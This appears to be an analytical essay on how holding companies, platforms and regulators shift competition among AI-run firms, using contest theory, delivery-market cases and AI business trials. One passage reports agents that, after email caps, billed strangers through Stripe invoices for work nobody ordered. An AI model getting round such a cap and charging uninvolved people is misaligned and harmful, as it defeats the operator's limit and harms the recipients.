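# Whether Added Institutional Layers Raise or Lower Competition Among AI-Run Organizations

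## AI-run organizations, institutional layers and competitive pressure

In an AI-run organization, AI systems make the day-to-day decisions that people make elsewhere, including how to spend money. Few such organizations exist yet, most are experiments, and almost all have lost money. If they become common, they will compete with one another for customers, suppliers and capital, usually under the authority of an owner, platform, regulator or government that can forbid some of this competition. Such restrictions may reduce competition, but it may also reappear between larger units or in forms the rules do not cover.

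Suppose a city has twelve food-delivery firms, each run by an AI system that sets prices, pays couriers and buys advertising. Three parent companies then buy four firms each. Firms with the same parent now have little reason to undercut each other, because the parent that pays for one firm's discount also loses the sale at another. But each parent also has four firms' worth of cash to spend competing against the other two. The added layer of ownership may therefore reduce competition, or it may shift competition from the individual firms to their parents.

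Human delivery companies have done both. Delivery Hero bought a non-controlling 16% stake in its rival Glovo. The two firms then agreed not to hire each other's staff and shared sensitive commercial information, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). This continued from 2018 until 2022, when Delivery Hero took full control of Glovo. Fortune (2025) reported that the European Commission fined the two firms €329 million, and that its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said the minority stake had made the cartel easier to run.

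China's delivery market, by contrast, was fiercely competitive in 2025 even though three large groups dominate it, Meituan, Alibaba and JD.com. After JD.com entered early that year, all three spent heavily on subsidies to take orders from one another. Meituan's core local-commerce unit, which includes food delivery, earned 13.49 billion yuan in the first quarter, a margin of 21.0%. In the third quarter it lost 14.07 billion, according to 彻诺 (2026), in *外卖大战打了一年半，三家都说自己在好转*, a review of the three companies' accounts.

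### The terms

A firm in which AIs make all the decisions is AI-run even if a human signs the papers, but a firm whose human manager asks a chatbot for advice is not. In *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run*, a blog post about keeping AI under human control, Byrnes points out that a legal ban on AI-run companies would be trivial to get around, because a human front man could sign while AIs made all the decisions.

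An institutional layer is a body or set of rules that sits above several organizations and can bind them, such as a holding company, a platform, a federal government or a treaty. Layers differ in reach. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organization governs every AI agent, shared environments in which several organizations accept common rules, and open settings with no central authority. In the delivery city, each parent has full authority over its own four firms and none over the other eight, so it can end a price war among its own firms but not one with the others.

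A level is the size of the competing units: agents, firms, corporate groups, states or blocs. The purchases added a level, corporate groups, to a city that previously had only firms. Competitive pressure is how strongly an organization's survival or income depends on outdoing its rivals.

### Three measures of pressure

One measure of competitive pressure is the dissipation rate, which comes from the theory of contests. In a contest, rivals spend resources to win a larger share of a prize and do not get those resources back. The dissipation rate is their total spending as a share of the prize's value. Suppose delivery in the city would yield $100 million a year in profit if no firm spent anything on taking customers from the others. If each of the twelve firms spends $6 million a year on taking customers, their total spending is $72 million, and the dissipation rate is 72%.

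The value of a real prize is harder to measure. 钛媒体's *外卖大战一年账单* estimates that one year of the Chinese delivery war cost about 150 billion yuan. At its early-2025 pace, the Meituan unit that includes delivery would have earned about 54 billion yuan in a year, so the competing groups spent nearly three years of that profit in one. But the winner of a delivery market may hold it for a decade, and the same spending is 28% of ten years' profit. The comparison has other flaws, such as counting the unit's profit from other businesses, but the choice of time horizon makes the biggest difference.

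Another way to gauge competitive pressure is to look at which firms close. Survival depends heavily on performance if the weakest firms close and the strongest never do, but not if somebody covers the losses, however much the firms spend. JD.com's new-business segment, which contains its delivery arm, lost 9.85 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 but kept operating alongside the company's profitable retail business. Judged by survival, pressure in the delivery war looks low, since all three groups are still competing.

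Profit margins are the most familiar gauge of competition, and thin ones usually go with strong competition, but the average margin can rise even when competition increases. For example, two delivery firms might each charge $10 an order and deliver 50 orders, with costs of $4 an order at one and $8 at the other. If customers start comparing prices, the lower-cost firm might cut its price to $8 and win 90 of the 100 orders, while the other charges $9 and keeps 10. Every customer then pays less and each firm's own margin falls, but the average margin across the market rises from 40% to 46% because most of the orders have moved to the firm with the higher margin.

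In *Competition*, Boone (2008) examined nine ways of modelling more intense competition and found that margins and market concentration can each rise or fall. The profit of an efficient firm relative to a less efficient one rises reliably, and in the two-firm example that ratio goes from 3 to 36. A related measure, the elasticity of profit with respect to cost, shows how sharply a firm's profits fall when its costs rise. *How (not) to measure competition* (2007) compared this elasticity with margins in firm-level data. The two agreed well on average, but margins tended to misrepresent changes in competition over time in concentrated markets with few firms. This matters here because mergers and holding companies create such markets.

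Competitive pressure among AI-run firms can also look mild when measured by survival but severe when measured by profit. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly simulated a market of eight companies for 500 days. Only 16 of the 216 companies in the main trials went bankrupt, but 145 ended up worth less than they had started with. A parent company can widen the gap between the two measures by keeping its subsidiaries in business while they spend more on competing.

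### Who gains from the fight

A high dissipation rate can still benefit the public. When a delivery firm hands out coupons, its owners lose money but diners get cheaper meals. Customers also benefit from spending on faster couriers and better software. Other spending only moves income from one rival to another, or from customers to firms, and uses up effort without improving the service. For example, Feng (2026), in *Dishing the dirt*, reported allegations in China's official media that Meituan had paid merchants to expose a rival's practices, while facing similar complaints itself.

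Less competition can therefore be harmful. The Delivery Hero cartel saved its members money at the expense of workers, who had fewer employers bidding for them. In the Commission's view, it also harmed customers.

Profit figures alone cannot show whether rivalry is useful. In CEO Arena (Yan and colleagues), when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced a simple rule-following manager, its own company did about $132,000 better on average, while the eight companies together did about $90,000 worse. With GPT-6 Astra in charge, both its own company and the eight companies together did better. These results don't establish that Sol's gains were merely redistribution, because CEO Arena adds up only company results and leaves out any benefit to customers.

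### What a new layer can do

The simplest possible effect of an added layer is less competition overall. In the delivery city, the sister firms would stop competing with each other, the parents would keep modest budgets, and total spending would drop from $72 million to perhaps $45 million.

Upward relocation is a rise in competition between larger units when competition inside them falls. Here the sister firms stop competing with each other, and each of the three parents then spends $24 million competing against the other two. Total spending is still $72 million, but the competition is now between corporate groups instead of firms. Anyone who looked only inside the groups would wrongly conclude that total competition had fallen.

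In sideways relocation, competition stays at the same level but firms use a different instrument. If the city bans discounts, for example, the firms may spend the money on advertising, courier bonuses or lawsuits instead. China may be an example. On June 17, Xu (2026) reported in *China proposes ban on ‘irrational’ food-delivery subsidies to end price wars* that draft rules targeted predatory pricing and included a duty to disclose subsidy data. The press reported the smear allegations five days later. This order proves little, since the alleged conduct may well predate the draft.

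A layer can also increase competition overall. Each parent might spend $30 million because it can draw on profits from its other businesses, raising the total to $90 million. Something like this probably happened in Chinese delivery. JD.com's new businesses lost 15.74 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, and a stand-alone newcomer would have struggled to find anyone willing to fund losses that large.

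These effects can overlap, since total rivalry can rise or fall when a layer relocates it. It is also easy to credit a layer with a change that had other causes. Radar Digital's *Meituan maintains profit as delivery war retreats* (2026) reported that Meituan's local-commerce margin had recovered from minus 21% to 7.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The recovery began months before the draft subsidy rules, which might otherwise seem to explain it. The unit's loss had already shrunk to 2.03 billion yuan in the first quarter.

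### How far AI-run businesses have come

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), from Princeton, is the most detailed simulation of an AI-run company. Each of sixteen models ran a fictional software business three times, for 500 simulated days per run, starting with $1 million in cash and no customers. The models had 34 tools that let them set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients. They had to infer what customers wanted and how satisfied they were from cancellations, complaints and sales records. A run ended early if the cash balance dropped below zero.

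That happened in 25 of the 48 runs. Only three models finished above the starting balance in their best run: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Sol's other two runs went bankrupt at around day 190. A fixed set of rules, with no language model, made $15.8 million. The comparison slightly favors the rules because the Princeton team searched through many versions and kept the best one.

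CEO-Bench also allows competitive pressure to be varied. Whenever the AI-run company improves its product, a scripted competitor responds, raising customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the improvement. Chen and colleagues varied this response with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in charge. Weakening the competitor generally made the task easier, and removing it made the task much easier, so poor management only partly explains why these companies fail. The better models also reduced the pressure somewhat by focusing on improvements aimed at one group of customers, which the competitor matches more slowly. Claude Fable 5 put 88% of its development money into such improvements, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt every time.

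Trials with real money have gone worse. In December 2026 the research company Andon Labs published MMM-Bench, in which three leading models each founded five real businesses. Faisal (2026) describes the set-up in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Every business got $1,000, a bank account, a payment service, web hosting and email. The models had to think of something to sell, build a website and find customers without human help. The rules banned cold outreach and required delivery within 24 hours. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours. The results below combine Faisal's totals with the per-business figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

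| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All fifteen businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, excluding the cost of running the models. None spent all of its $1,000. Astra, the model that ranked first, sold nothing. It had concluded that inactivity was the most profitable plan, based more on pessimism than on data, according to Andon Labs' remarks in 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Claude's funeral-programme business took in the most, $338, but also made the biggest loss. The businesses ran for only three days, so the ranking is weak evidence about which model manages best. The sales figures are more useful. Every sale came through Google Ads, and Claude turned 1.7% of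 clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business.

Bottleneck Labs, another group that tests autonomous businesses, set fewer limits in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*. The model ran a live iPhone app for 24 hours, starting with 61 users and $350 and finishing with 66 users, $250.50 and no new revenue. It spent the other $99.50 on fifty paid testers, whom it encouraged to buy the app. In the last twelve hours it changed the price six times and ended by giving the app away.

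The second trial, in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven models $300 each and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. They earned nothing from customers. Their combined balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, and running the models cost about another $2,800. The agents sent 2,797 emails in total. When email providers capped Qwen 3.8's outgoing messages, it started sending invoices through the payment company Stripe instead, because Stripe delivers those itself. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Grok 4.5 hit a similar cap and did the same, for $81. Bottleneck Labs voided all the invoices.

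In this small example of sideways relocation, an outside body restricted one way of reaching customers, and two agents independently switched to a worse one. MMM-Bench banned all cold outreach, and the models' sales there came from advertising. The two trials used different models and budgets, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a ban on the behavior it is meant to prevent (bothering strangers) may be harder to get around than a cap on one channel.

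Some AI-run businesses don't lose money. Andon Labs has operated an AI-run vending machine at Anthropic's office for about a year, and its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better." But an office machine probably faces little competition. The AI-run shop in San Francisco, which has other shops around it, was losing money fast in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In a simulated vending business, GPT-6 Astra ended the simulated year with $15,515 on average, the top score that month in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000.

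### Why ask before they make a profit

An unprofitable firm can put pressure on others as long as someone pays its bills. China's delivery groups showed this at great expense. Strangers who opened Qwen's invoices also had to deal with a company that had never earned any money.

Losses also matter less when another attempt is cheap. The average business in MMM-Bench lost $183, so an owner could start a thousand for about $183,000, plus computing costs, and keep the ones that worked. Byrnes argues that many people may prefer to run one good business themselves with an AI's advice, but it takes only one person to launch 100,000 at once. A successful AI-run firm is also easy to copy, which changes how selection acts on groups of firms. If AI-run firms become profitable, the number of competitors could rise much faster than lawmakers or courts are used to.

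The first institutional layers are already appearing. Andon Labs ran MMM-Bench on Pion, its own platform for autonomous companies, and in September it announced that it was opening Pion to others. The operator of such a platform decides whether the businesses on it may send unsolicited email, how fast they must deliver and when they must give refunds. For now, those rules apply to a handful of companies selling Santa visits and funeral programmes, and they are very easy to change.

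## Contests within and between groups: when a second layer reduces waste

Economists studied added layers long before AI, because people in universities, governments and large companies also spend time fighting over budgets. Their models mostly concern effort that produces nothing and only changes who gets what, such as lobbying head office for more money. The models fit restaurant discounts less well, because a discount saves the customer money.

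### The Tullock contest

Most of the models build on a contest that the economist Gordon Tullock made popular. Each rival decides how much to spend and then receives a share of the prize equal to its share of everyone's spending. A firm that pays for 20% of the advertising in a city gets 20% of the profit. (In another version, it gets a 20% chance of winning everything.)

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and a firm's rivals together spend Y. If the firm spends x, it earns x/(x + Y) − x. It should keep spending until one more dollar brings in only one dollar, which happens when Y/(x + Y)² = 1. If N identical firms all do this, each spends (N − 1)/N², and together they spend (N − 1)/N of the prize. Two firms therefore waste half the prize, and twelve, as in the delivery city, waste 11/12, or 0.917.

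With a prize of $100 million, each of the twelve firms spends about $7.6 million to win a share worth $8.3 million, and keeps $0.7 million. They would all be better off if every firm halved its spending, because the shares would stay the same. But any one of them could then gain by spending a little more than the others.

Decisiveness measures how much a small lead in spending changes who wins. The model includes it by raising each firm's spending to a power r before calculating the shares. With r = 1, shares are proportional to spending. With r close to 0, spending hardly matters, and with a very large r the biggest spender takes everything. For values of r up to 1, total spending is r(N − 1)/N. The delivery firms' spending of $72 million corresponds to an r of about 0.79. If customers let software pick the best offer, r would probably rise, since a small lead would decide more orders.

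### Splitting the contest in two

In 1990 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued that new levels of management create more opportunities for lobbying, because each added executive with authority is one more person worth influencing. *Distributional conflict in organizations* (Inderst, Müller and Wärneryd, 2007) retells a case that seems to support this. At the American retailer Sears, one part of the company bought goods from suppliers and another ran the stores. A drill that cost Black and Decker $9 to make sold for $29.95. The buyers had the supplier bill the stores about $18 and put part of the difference into a fund that the buyers controlled. By the 1970s store staff were openly accusing the buyers of spending such funds on themselves.

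The Sears case shows that divisions fight, but it doesn't show that the same people would have fought less without them. *Distributional Conflict and Jurisdictional Organization* (Wärneryd, 1997) makes that comparison for governments, but only in a theoretical model. In it, a federal hierarchy wastes less on fights over national income than a single central government does. Inderst and colleagues then applied the idea to companies.

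In their model, groups first compete for shares of the prize, and the members of each group then compete for whatever their group has won. The members pay for both rounds themselves. With the twelve delivery firms in three groups of four and r = 1, the Tullock formula implies that the firms in each group waste three quarters of their group's share in the second round. Competition within groups therefore wastes 0.75 of the prize in total.

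Each firm nets only one sixteenth of what its group wins, because it receives a quarter and spends three quarters of that to get it. In the earlier round, a firm deciding whether to spend a dollar for its group therefore weighs the whole dollar against a sixteenth of the gain, and would rather let the other three firms pay. Because of this free-riding, the three groups compete as if the prize were worth 1/16, and they spend 2/3 of that, or 0.042. The two rounds together cost 0.792, compared with 0.917 for the single contest.

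The same calculation for other equal groupings of the twelve firms gives these totals:

| Grouping | Spent inside groups | Spent between groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flat contest | – | – | 0.917 |
| 2 groups of 6 | 0.833 | 0.014 | 0.847 |
| 3 groups of 4 | 0.750 | 0.042 | 0.792 |
| 4 groups of 3 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.750 |
| 6 groups of 2 | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.708 |

Smaller groups waste less on internal fights, but their members also free-ride less, so the groups spend more fighting each other. Total spending still falls as groups shrink, but only up to a point, because twelve groups of one would bring back the flat contest. One line in both the 2002 draft and the published paper inverts the fraction in the flat contest's total, giving N/(N − 1) times r instead of (N − 1)/N times r. The correct version appears a few pages later.

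Inderst and colleagues offer this as one reason companies such as DuPont and General Motors reorganized in the 1920s. These companies replaced divisions for functions, such as manufacturing and sales, with divisions for products, brands or regions. If a company has more products than functions, this change gives it more and smaller divisions, so the model predicts less infighting.

An authority that fixed each group's share in advance would also save the 0.042 that groups spend fighting each other. Fixing the shares is the same as breaking up the organization when the groups are equal in size, but when they are very unequal, a break-up can increase waste.

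Total spending is lowest when the groups are unequal. Inderst, Müller and Wärneryd (2005), in *Influence costs and hierarchy*, found that the hierarchy with the least wasteful lobbying is strongly lopsided. If one delivery firm is in a group by itself and the other eleven form a second group, the lone firm keeps every dollar it wins, while each of the eleven can expect only 1/121 of what its group wins. The lone firm therefore takes more than 99% of the prize almost unopposed, and total spending falls to 0.016. A low dissipation rate can thus simply reflect one firm's dominance, and in this example the other eleven each earn less than a hundredth of what they would have earned in the flat contest.

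### Who fights for the group

The saving depends on free-riding, which depends on who pays for the contest between groups. Suppose a parent company pays for it, and cares about the combined income of its four firms after they have finished fighting each other. The firms spend 75 cents of every dollar the parent wins on that internal fight, so the parent values the prize at 0.25. Three such parents spend 0.167 competing with each other. Adding the 0.75 spent inside the groups gives 0.917, exactly the cost of the flat contest, so the second layer saves nothing without free-riding. This holds for any number of equal groups when r = 1.

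The result also depends on what else the parent can do:

| How the groups are run | Inside | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms pay voluntarily for their group's fight | 0.750 | 0.042 | 0.792 |
| Parent pays and cares about income after infighting | 0.750 | 0.167 | 0.917 |
| Parent pays and cares only about the group's share | 0.750 | 0.667 | 1.417 |
| Parent pays and can stop the infighting | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

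In the worst case, a parent that wants the largest possible empire ignores how much its firms waste, and the rivals together spend more than the prize is worth. In general, the second layer wastes less than the flat contest here only if whoever fights for the group gains less than 25 cents from each extra dollar the group receives. *Distributional Conflict in Organizations* (2002), an early draft by Inderst, Müller and Wärneryd, contains a broader result that the layer always helps if the representatives' stakes are low enough. An elected university dean, for example, has a low stake because the dean lobbies for the whole faculty but has to share the money with every colleague and then compete with them for it.

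AI-run groups may look less like that faculty. Four firms run by copies of the same model, all instructed to maximize the parent's profit, have no reason to leave the work to each other and little reason to fight over the parent's budget. If AI-run groups behave this way, the last row of the table describes them best. In that row, total spending is about a quarter lower than in the flat contest, but all the remaining spending is between corporate groups, a clear case of upward relocation. If the owner instead tells the parent's AI to maximize market share and lets the subsidiaries compete for funds, the groups could end up closer to the row above.

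A layer can also make things worse if the people in it profit from the fighting. Inderst and colleagues consider a corrupt organization in which managers receive part of what their subordinates spend on influencing them, for example as dinners or bribes. That part only changes hands, so it isn't wasted. But managers of groups with more infighting can expect more bribes, so they fight harder to bring money into those groups.

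Suppose half of all lobbying expenditure benefits someone higher up. With three groups of four, the units and their managers together spend 1.0, of which 0.5 is lost. In the flat contest, the units spend 0.917 and the loss is 0.458. In this example, the layer does more harm than good whenever managers capture more than a third of the spending. Managers can benefit from this spending without taking bribes. A marketplace that sells advertising to competing shops, for example, earns more when the shops compete harder.

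### When both contests run at once

Inderst and colleagues assume that the groups settle their fight before the members start theirs. Münster (2004), in *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*, drops this assumption because a company's departments usually compete for the budget while the people within each department compete with each other. Münster also lets people do useful work, so the prize is whatever they produce rather than a fixed sum.

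There are n people in G equal groups. Each has one unit of time to divide between working, fighting inside the group and fighting other groups. Total output is the sum of all working time, raised to the power h. The number a is the decisiveness of the fights inside groups, and γ is the part of a group's output that contracts leave open to fighting, with the rest going to members in equal parts. The corresponding numbers for the fight between groups are b and δ. Weak property rights mean a high γ or δ. With a and b no greater than 1, the average person divides the time as follows:

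- Fighting between groups: y = bδ(G − 1)/D
- Fighting inside the group: x = aγ(n − G)/D
- Working: e = h/D
- In all three, D = aγ(n − G) + bδ(G − 1) + h

Only the products aγ and bδ matter, so each can serve as a single measure of how intense the conflict is at its level.

With twelve people in three groups, and h, aγ and bδ all equal to 1, the average person spends 75% of the time fighting inside the group, 16.7% fighting other groups and 8.3% working. Conflict takes up 91.7% of the time, the same as in the flat contest. When conflict is equally intense at both levels, the number of groups doesn't affect this total. Münster concludes that the saving in Wärneryd's model came mainly from holding the contest between groups first. People hold back in that contest because they know that winning a bigger share will make their colleagues fight harder over it afterwards. They don't have this reason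 to hold back when both contests happen at once.

Suppose each group adopts a contract that divides 80% of its output equally and leaves 20% to fight over. This cuts aγ from 1 to 0.2. Fighting inside groups falls from 0.75 to 0.375, while fighting between groups rises from 0.167 to 0.417. Total conflict falls from 0.917 to 0.792. (This matches the total in the two-round contest above only by coincidence.) Working time rises from 0.083 to 0.208, so output is two and a half times as large.

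The contract frees 37.5% of each person's time. Two thirds of that time goes into fighting other groups and one third into work, so this is partial upward relocation.

Whether the contract is worth having depends on how much damage each kind of fighting does. An hour of fighting inside a group may waste only the hour of work it replaces, as when two managers argue over a budget. An hour of fighting between groups may do more damage. Two corporate groups that sabotage each other's payment systems, for example, also harm customers and couriers. In the example, the contract makes everyone worse off on balance if an hour of fighting between groups does more than 1.5 times as much damage as an hour of fighting inside them. This threshold seems easy to exceed if the larger units are states, and harder if they are food-delivery companies.

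Dividing people into more groups reduces total conflict only if bδ is smaller than aγ. This is true when the contest between groups is less decisive than the contests inside them and property rights between groups are no weaker than those within them. It can also be true when only one of these conditions is met, if the advantage there is large enough to outweigh the disadvantage on the other. If bδ is larger than aγ, a single group is best. In the example, aγ was 0.2 after the contract and bδ was still 1, so putting all twelve people in one group under the same contract would have reduced the share of their time spent on conflict from 0.792 to 0.688.

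The upward shift in this model happens because time is limited. People who stop fighting their colleagues spend some of the freed time fighting outsiders. Münster also tried a version with a fixed prize and no limit on effort, in which reducing conflict within a group has no effect on how hard it fights other groups. AI-run organizations could resemble either version. A firm with a fixed computing budget has to take capacity from one use to give it to another. A firm that can rent as much computing as it likes at a steady price already fights outside rivals as hard as is profitable, so less internal conflict gives it no reason to fight them harder.

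The evidence from human groups is also uneven. Münster cites a survey of psychology and anthropology research that found that competition with outsiders makes groups more cohesive. Upward relocation depends on the reverse effect, in which cohesion makes a group more hostile to outsiders, but there is much less evidence for that.

### The order of the fights

In 1931, as Japan took over Manchuria, the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek chose to fight the Communists at home before resisting the invasion. After 1937 the two Chinese sides agreed to a truce and fought Japan first. Dasgupta and Gupta (2024) use this history in *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests* to introduce the general question of whether it matters which fight comes first.

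The paper compares three arrangements for two equal groups in a Tullock contest with a fixed prize. In the first, the groups compete against each other, and then the winning group's members compete for the prize. In the second, the members of each group compete to choose a champion, who then faces the other group's champion. In the third, everyone competes at both levels simultaneously.

With two members in each group, total spending is 0.625 if the contest between groups comes first. It is 0.75 if the contests within groups come first or if both run at once, which is also what four people would spend in a flat contest. A second layer therefore reduces spending only when the contest between groups comes first. Spending between groups is 0.125 in that case, 0.25 if both contests run at once, and 0.5 if the winners within each group meet last, because those winners fight hardest when they have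 no one left to share the prize with.

If the groups choose for themselves when to fight each other and when to fight internally, they end up with a wasteful arrangement. When both fight each other first, each member's expected gain is 0.094. If one group switches to fighting at both levels at once, the expected gain rises to 0.111 for its own members and falls to 0.056 for the other group's. The other group then does better by switching too, and everyone gets 0.0625. Dasgupta and Gupta assume here that a group loses the prize if it puts off the outside fight altogether, so neither group settles its internal fight first.

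An authority above both groups could prevent this by setting the order. In Dasgupta and Gupta's example, provinces first lobby the national government for an infrastructure project, and only then do districts in the winning province lobby the provincial government over where to build it. AI-run groups might have trouble keeping to such an order. A parent company that revised its subsidiaries' budgets every hour would in effect be running both contests at once, unless a rule required it to keep the budgets fixed for a while.

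These results are most reliable for small groups. Münster studied the same simultaneous contest and found that with two groups of five, there is no equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike. The formulas for larger groups may therefore describe an outcome that wouldn't occur.

Dasgupta and Gupta also consider a divided group that faces a single, united opponent. A coalition of four has a one in five chance of winning if it fights at both levels at once, and one in seventeen if it fights the opponent first, because its members free-ride. If it can safely put off the outside fight and choose a champion, its chance rises to one in two. Total spending also rises, to 0.688. It is only 0.103 when the outside fight comes first, because the coalition hardly fights back. A group can have good reasons to settle its internal conflicts even when this greatly increases total spending.

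### Laboratory contests with people

The models assume that everyone calculates correctly and wants only money. *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010) tested how people actually behave. The figures here come from a 2007 draft of the paper.

Students at the University of Nottingham played twenty rounds against the same opponents, either alone or in teams of four. In every round each student received 1,000 points and could spend any number of them on the contest. A team's chance of winning was its share of the points both sides spent, and every member of the winning team received another 1,000 points. A team of selfish players should spend 250 points in total, the same as a single player, because each member gains 1,000 points from a win whatever the team's size.

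In the last five rounds, individuals facing individuals spent 448 points on average, and teams facing teams spent 642 per team. The gap was clear over all twenty rounds but no longer statistically significant by the end. Teams also relied heavily on a few members. By the final rounds, the member who spent least contributed only 12% as much as the one who spent most.

In another version, teammates saw what each had contributed and could punish one another, giving up one point for every three they took from a teammate. Students did this throughout, mostly to members who had contributed little, although selfish players never should, because it costs money and comes too late to change the round. The lowest contributor now spent 52% as much as the highest, and spending per team in the last five rounds rose to 1,530 points. Including the cost of the punishments, the two sides lost 869% of the predicted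 amount, which is more than the prize was worth.

Punishment reduced free-riding, as a stricter parent or a better monitoring system might, but each team then fought the other much harder. Coordination can explain part of this increase. A team acting as a single player with a prize of 4,000 points would spend 1,000, four times what four selfish members would spend together. Perfectly coordinated AI agents would presumably also spend about 1,000. The students spent another 530 points, perhaps because of rivalry or the fear of punishment, and it is less clear that AI agents would do the same.

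Nobody in these teams competed over how to share the winnings. Majerczyk, Sheremeta and Tian (2019) added that second contest in *Adding Tournament to Tournament*. The 144 students competed in teams of three for ten periods and could chat with their teammates before each decision. Each student had 60 points to spend per period, and the prizes totaled 360 points. Depending on the version, students could improve their chances against the other team, their own teammates, both or neither. The table compares average spending with what selfish players should spend and gives the resulting dissipation rate.

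| Contest | Predicted spending per person | Actual spending per person | Share of prize spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.5 | 16% |
| Inside teams only | 20 | 25.1 | 42% |
| Between teams only | 10 | 42.6 | 71% |
| Both | 30 | 47.2 | 79% |

The contest between teams had by far the larger effect. It should have produced less spending than the contest inside teams, since members could free-ride, but it produced much more, as one would expect if chatting teammates acted partly as a single player. Adding the internal contest made little further difference on average, although it cut the number of zero contributions from 103 to 31.

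The chat messages help explain why. When students competed only with their own teammates, they often agreed to go easy on each other, and some took turns at winning. Messages of this kind came up in 60% of the team discussions, but in only 15% once there was also a rival team to beat. The outside contest broke up agreements that had been saving everyone money. In the models, a second layer reduces waste partly because people hold back when fighting for their group, but these students fought harder.

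Neither experiment included a flat contest among all the players, so neither can show directly whether a second layer raises or lowers spending. They still cast doubt on the size of the predicted saving, which depends on free-riding between teammates. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015), a review of such experiments, reports that people spent more than the theory predicts in almost all of them, sometimes up to five times as much. Larger groups also tended to beat smaller ones, even in contests where free-riding should have made them lose. This counts against the lopsided hierarchy described earlier, in which a small group takes nearly everything from a large one.

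Sheremeta's review also covers ways to improve cooperation within groups, including punishment, communication and leadership. When groups compete for a prize, better cooperation within them automatically intensifies competition between them, so an organization can rarely have both internal cooperation and weak competition with its rivals. One exception is a ranking with no prize. In several experiments, people cooperated more with their own group after learning how it compared with others, even though the groups could take nothing from each other.

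Communication between rival groups can also reduce spending in a contest, and so can the way a group pays its leader. In an experiment by the economist Gerald Eisenkopf that Sheremeta describes, leaders got their members to spend the least when the leaders earned more from low spending, and the most when they earned more from high spending. Members followed a leader's advice more closely if the leader received a fixed payment. The owner of an AI-run group makes a similar choice when writing the parent system's instructions, which are far easier to change than a human executive's contract.

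## Selection between groups when competition inside them is suppressed

Contest models hold the set of rivals fixed and are used to predict how much they spend. Over a longer period the rivals change, because owners close firms that lose money and copy firms that do well. Biologists call this process selection. Multilevel selection acts on the members of groups and on whole groups at the same time. An institutional layer can stop selection among members while leaving selection among groups in place.

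### The Price equation

The Price equation splits a change in a population into these two parts. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, writes it for organizations. If p is a trait and w is fitness, meaning the number of copies a firm leaves in the next round, then:

w̄ Δp̄ = Cov(w_g, p_g) + E[Cov(w_i, p_i)]

The left side is average fitness times the change in the average trait. On the right, the covariance over groups (g) measures how strongly groups with more of the trait outgrow other groups. The covariance over individual firms (i), averaged over all groups, measures how strongly firms with the trait outgrow others in their own group.

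Take two federations of delivery firms of equal size. Some firms cooperate by lending couriers to other members at busy times. Each firm's fitness is 10, plus 5 times the share of cooperators in its federation, minus 1 if it cooperates.

| | Federation A | Federation B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80% | 20% |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 13 | 10 |
| Fitness of a non-cooperator | 14 | 11 |
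| Average fitness | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Cooperators after one round | 78.8% | 18.5% |

The share of cooperators falls within both federations, but their share of all firms rises from 50% to 51.7% because the more cooperative federation has grown faster and now contains 55% of the firms. According to van den Bergh and Gowdy (2009), in *A Group Selection Perspective on Economic Behavior, Institutions and Organizations*, an influential critic of group selection in biology wrongly assumed that a trait declining in every group must also decline overall.

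In the equation, the difference between federations contributes 0.36 and the differences inside them contribute −0.16. Dividing the sum, 0.20, by the average fitness of 12 gives the rise of 1.7 percentage points.

Now suppose an institution removes the cost of cooperating, for example by making borrowers pay for the couriers. All firms in federation A then have a fitness of 14, and all firms in B have 11. Cooperators rise to 53.6%, and the whole change comes from differences between the federations. Those differences now contribute 3.6 points, up from 3.0, because federation A no longer carries most of the cost of lending.

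The institution makes much more difference in the long run. Without it, the overall share of cooperators peaks at 59% in the eighth round and then falls toward zero, as non-cooperators keep gaining in both federations. With it, the share climbs toward 80% as A crowds out B. It can't go higher, because selection between the federations can't raise the overall share above the 80% already in A.

Harré acknowledges that the equation is bookkeeping. It relies only on covariances, so it can't show what caused a group to grow. This version also assumes that copies match their originals exactly.

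### Repressed competition

*Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) ranks the suppression of competition inside groups alongside kinship as a major force behind cooperation in nature. Biologists first understood this suppression in meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Each chromosome in a pair normally has an equal chance of ending up in an egg or sperm cell, so it can't gain by beating its partner and gains only if the whole organism has more offspring. A parent company would suppress competition among its subsidiaries in a similar way if it distributed its computing budget among them by lottery.

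In Frank's model, the members of a group divide a common resource. Each can invest in grabbing a larger share, which damages the group, and can also invest in policing the others. Without policing, investment in grabbing settles at 1 minus the relatedness of the group. Relatedness is close to 1 for near-identical members and 1/n for n unrelated ones. Four unrelated firms therefore destroy three quarters of what their group could have produced, the same share that four firms waste in a simple Tullock contest.

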